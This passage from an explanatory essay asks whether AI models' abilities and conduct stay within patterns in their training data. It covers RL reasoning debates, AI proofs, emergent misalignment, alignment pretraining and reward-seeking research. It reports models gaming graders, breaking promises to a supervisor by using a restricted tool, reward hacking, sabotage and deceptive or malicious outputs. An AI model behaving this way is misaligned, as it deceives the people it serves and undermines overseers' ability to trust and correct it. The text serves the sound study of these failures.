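If 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@3 for that problem is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. The score for a test is the average over all its problems. Talkie's Python score was a pass@100.

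Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

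| Model | Problems it can solve | Chance of success per attempt on those | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 6 of 10 | 80% | 48% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions already within their range but had narrowed that range. They also found that most of the trained models' solutions were ones the original models were already likely to produce. Training a model on a stronger model's output, by contrast, could teach it new ways of reasoning.

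One objection is that a high pass@k can come from luck. If the answer to each problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in one well-known American competition, a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model they studied kept its lead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. However, another language model judged the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, so luck probably doesn't fully explain those models' high pass@k.

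Others argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, which is hard to explain as better use of existing abilities.

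The most controlled test is in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the model could handle longer combinations it had never practised. Training on single functions did not have this effect, nor did imitating correct solutions to combinations. As in the SCAN experiments with "jump twice", the model needed to practise combining the parts as well as learn each one.

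Part of the disagreement comes from measuring ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so with unlimited attempts every model would have a pass@k of 100%. Asking whether a model "already could" solve a problem is therefore useful only for a realistic number of attempts.

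With such a limit, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, which for most purposes means never. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time. It can then learn from those successes and move on to harder problems. Yue and colleagues' finding is good evidence that short training on a fixed set of problems mainly makes a model more reliable, but not that models must stay within the range they had before, as the longer experiments and the mathematical results of 2026 confirm.

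### Old methods, new results and new concepts

A result can be new even if every method behind it is old. In September 2026, for instance, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released proofs that several equations for fluids can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The work had significant AI input, and Tao (2026) describes it as an extension of an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That approach repeatedly adds layers of small, rapidly varying corrections to a solution, with each layer amplifying the next.

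In November the two went further and dealt with the Navier–Stokes equations without external force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. It constructs an approximate solution by computer, then proves that an exact one lies close by. The result is new because nobody had completed this route before, but the overall plan was already in the literature.

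A new concept differs from a new result in that other people can use it on other problems. A transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly still failed to find Newton's law of gravity, which is more than a record of orbits. Mathematicians had expected the Riemann hypothesis to require a new concept too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao as saying in a March interview that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

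So far, the proof looks more like a new connection than a new concept. On an early reading, Tao thought that it made full use of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The chain of theta lifts may also turn out to be a new concept. If it can replace repeated roots elsewhere, mathematicians will be able to use it in proofs unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

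They cannot tell yet, because nobody has extracted a readable argument from the 17 million lines. Gamburd objects to accepting such a certificate without a demonstration that lets another person understand why the theorem is true. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. These objections don't support the ceiling claim, since a result can be correct and new before anyone understands it. But they are a good reason not to count the Riemann proof as a case of concept formation until someone can explain it or reuse its ideas.

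That may not always take long. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked the proof.

The amount of human guidance also varies. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but most of the results that OpenAI released together in October came from a single prompt each, according to Quanta Magazine, as summarised by Torres. Quanta counts 377 results, and Williams counts 706. Even if the lower count is right, a human expert probably did not supply the essential step every time, although people had posed the problems.

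### Tasks without a checker

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can check a proof completely. No comparable check exists for a business plan or a documentary. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Williams also raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

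Recent results on the Remote Labor Index count against the strongest form of this view. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

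Scores on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so progress is not confined to tasks with a perfect checker. The gap between these projects and checkable tasks could still be growing, since performance on checkable tasks has also risen very quickly and the best model still falls short on most of the projects. Some parts of a freelance project are also easy to check, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the right dimensions, and better results on those parts alone could raise the score.

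The index also doesn't test the ceiling claim directly, because it measures whether models can do open-ended work, not whether that work is unlike anything in their corpus. Clients commission the kinds of things people already make, so the web has many examples, though there is no complete check on the results. The Riemann proof had no precedent in any corpus but could be checked completely. The ceiling claim is therefore most plausible for tasks that are both new and impossible to check quickly, such as founding a field of research or designing an institution for unprecedented circumstances. A model attempting such a task has few examples to follow, and its developers may have to wait years to learn whether it succeeded.

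## Does a model's conduct also follow patterns in its corpus?

A system that can prove a new theorem will also meet situations that nobody prepared it for, so its developers need to predict its conduct as well as its ability. For example, they need to predict whether it will tell the truth when a lie would complete its task. They can train it on only a limited range of conversations and tasks, and hope that good behaviour carries over to the rest. Experiments suggest that what carries over depends partly on the characters portrayed in the corpus and partly on the behaviour rewarded later in training.

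### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant's replies contained code with security flaws. A common flaw is to paste a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker take control of the database. The models learned to write insecure code and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also began to behave in toxic ways when given general prompts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions models asserting that humans should be enslaved, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, with misalignment meaning conduct that conflicts with what developers intend. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

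Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code also had no such effect when the conversations framed the code as educational, so that the assistant was helping someone learn rather than harming an unsuspecting user.

Anyone predicting the models' conduct from the literal content of the fine-tuning data would therefore have been wrong. The data contained nothing about enslaving humans, and its programming flaws did not harm the model's general conduct when they had an innocent purpose.

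### Characters learned in pretraining

One explanation is that the fine-tuning selected a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate in pretraining. A corpus contains text by and about many sorts of people, and someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is likely to be dishonest in other ways too. A model has to learn such patterns to predict text well. Bayes' rule, which helped explain why GPT-4 sometimes preferred a likely answer to the right one, also gives a rough idea of how a few flawed programs could change a model's answers on other subjects.

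Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the assistant being malicious. Suppose also that malicious assistants put a flaw in half their programs, while helpful ones do so by accident in one in 20. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten. After three, the odds are about even, and after six they are about 1,000 to 1. If the user asked for a flawed program to use in a lesson, a helpful assistant would supply one too, so the flaw wouldn't change the odds. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why the purpose of the code could matter so much.

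Some evidence for this explanation comes from work on "persona vectors", which Qureshi describes in a summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans. Researchers compare a model's activations on examples with and without a trait, such as sycophancy or maliciousness, and use the difference to turn the trait up or down. Li and Webb used the same kind of arithmetic to switch a small network from one rule to another. Adjusting a trait is stronger evidence than decoding it, since word associations alone can reveal a good deal about emotions in a text. But it doesn't show that the model has a full conception of evil, as Qureshi notes, or that it acquired the trait in pretraining.

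The explanation would be more convincing if turning a trait down also reduced emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of adjustment among the best current defences against emergent misalignment. Another is inoculation prompting, which gives the model an explicit context for the bad behaviour during training so that the behaviour doesn't spread. Betley and colleagues' educational control works on the same principle.

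*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, so bad conduct that developers had suppressed returns. Both explanations trace the conduct to pretraining, but they predict different things about new fine-tuning data. If erosion were the only cause, educational insecure code should do similar damage, because it trains the model to write the same programs. The control therefore favours the character explanation, although erosion could still contribute.

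Good conduct can spread as well. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover. Erosion can't easily explain this, because the training added good behaviour. But the models could also have learned a general trait from the rewards themselves, without drawing on any character from the corpus.

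### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that has already been trained on a corpus, so they can't show how much that corpus contributed to the model's conduct. Web text includes many stories about murderous computers and many technical discussions of how AI might deceive people. Tice and colleagues varied how the corpus portrays AI, to test whether a model told that it is an AI assistant would behave like the AIs described in its training data.

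Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first corpus was ordinary web text. They removed most discussion of AI from the second, along with villainous machines and similar characters from fiction. The other two were ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in one set of documents behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and those in the other set behaved well.

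The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers wrote roughly 2,800 matching invented documents of each kind. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

| Corpus | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
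|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest result. The model did just as well on the textbook questions, so it had not simply memorised an answer for each scenario. But the two sets of questions share similar themes, such as deception and avoiding shutdown, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both.

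The evidence that bad portrayals cause bad conduct is weaker. On the article questions, the first and third models scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, though they could still have leaned strongly one way or the other on particular questions. The extra documents about badly behaved AI made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary web text makes models somewhat worse.

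All four models then went through the same later training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of the corpus lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. But the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad conduct early may make that conduct easier to target in later training. If so, counting good and bad portrayals in a corpus won't be enough to predict how a finished model behaves.

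Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After later training, models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The good examples didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. The character explanation could still be right, although it implies that a corpus with more well-behaved AIs should make a malicious one less likely. In the example with Bayes' rule, making malicious assistants ten times rarer would delay the change by just one flawed program, so a long run of fine-tuning could easily outweigh the good examples.

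Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for a more realistic test, and their later training didn't include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers now use heavily.

### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's attempts. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, just as the shape rule and the wall rule both fitted the fruit grower's photographs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second strategy reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a version of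 OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

To measure reward-seeking, the researchers changed what models had learned about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the grader and the users swap preferences. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

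$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences conflict by design, because a model trained only on documents about the grader might use comprehensions after inferring that users liked them too. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt, which capable models may recognise as a test.

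They applied this method to versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

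The same method worked on honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without it. The documents presented the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
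|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the documents about honesty, those about task completion doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about task completion hadn't made an honest model dishonest. Its 9% rate after the documents about honesty would look like good conduct to an evaluator who didn't know that it depended on what the model had learned about the grader.

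*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, notes that such a model could fail where grading is absent or no longer influences it. Ordinary tests of conduct are a poor guide to its behaviour in those situations, because a test is a kind of grading.

The method passed a reasonable check. When the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, the largest gaps on short Python tasks favoured the intended party each time. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The o3 result may therefore depend on the model, or on the amount and kind of reinforcement learning it had.

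Results on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating, are similarly mixed. Cheating in training is a warning sign about a model's conduct elsewhere but doesn't reliably predict it. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also became broadly misaligned, engaging in sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but became badly misaligned only on some tests.

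### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In experiments on small networks, more varied data usually helped because it made shortcuts fail. But in reinforcement learning, variety could encourage models to seek reward, since "do whatever the grader rewards" works in every training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

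To illustrate the argument, suppose that training lasts 1,000 steps and that every strategy that works in the current environment gains 1% in weight at each step. A habit specific to one environment, such as always checking a certain file, starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking.

- **One environment.** Both strategies grow at every step, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight at the end.
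- **Ten environments, with 100 steps in each.** Each environment's own habit grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking works in all ten and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends with nearly eight times the weight of any one habit.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* similarly found that the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking dominated. Both calculations assume that what a model learns in one environment carries over to the next, which may be only partly true of real models. Honestly trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so the argument explains why a general strategy might displace narrow habits but not why reward-seeking should displace good intentions. It would do so where the grader makes mistakes, because only the reward-seeker gains from them.

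Adding more examples may not solve the problem either. The fruit grower could make the wall rule fail by photographing pears on a table, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well on any new task. The grader would have to penalise the strategy itself, but it can't observe that strategy from the answers alone.

What a model learns in pretraining still matters, because rewards can strengthen only what it already does at least occasionally. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which strategies that are common at the start increase their lead over rarer ones. A corpus with more examples of well-behaved AI might therefore give good conduct a lead before training with rewards begins. But in the invented example, even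 a lead of 1,000 to 1 disappeared once there were ten environments.
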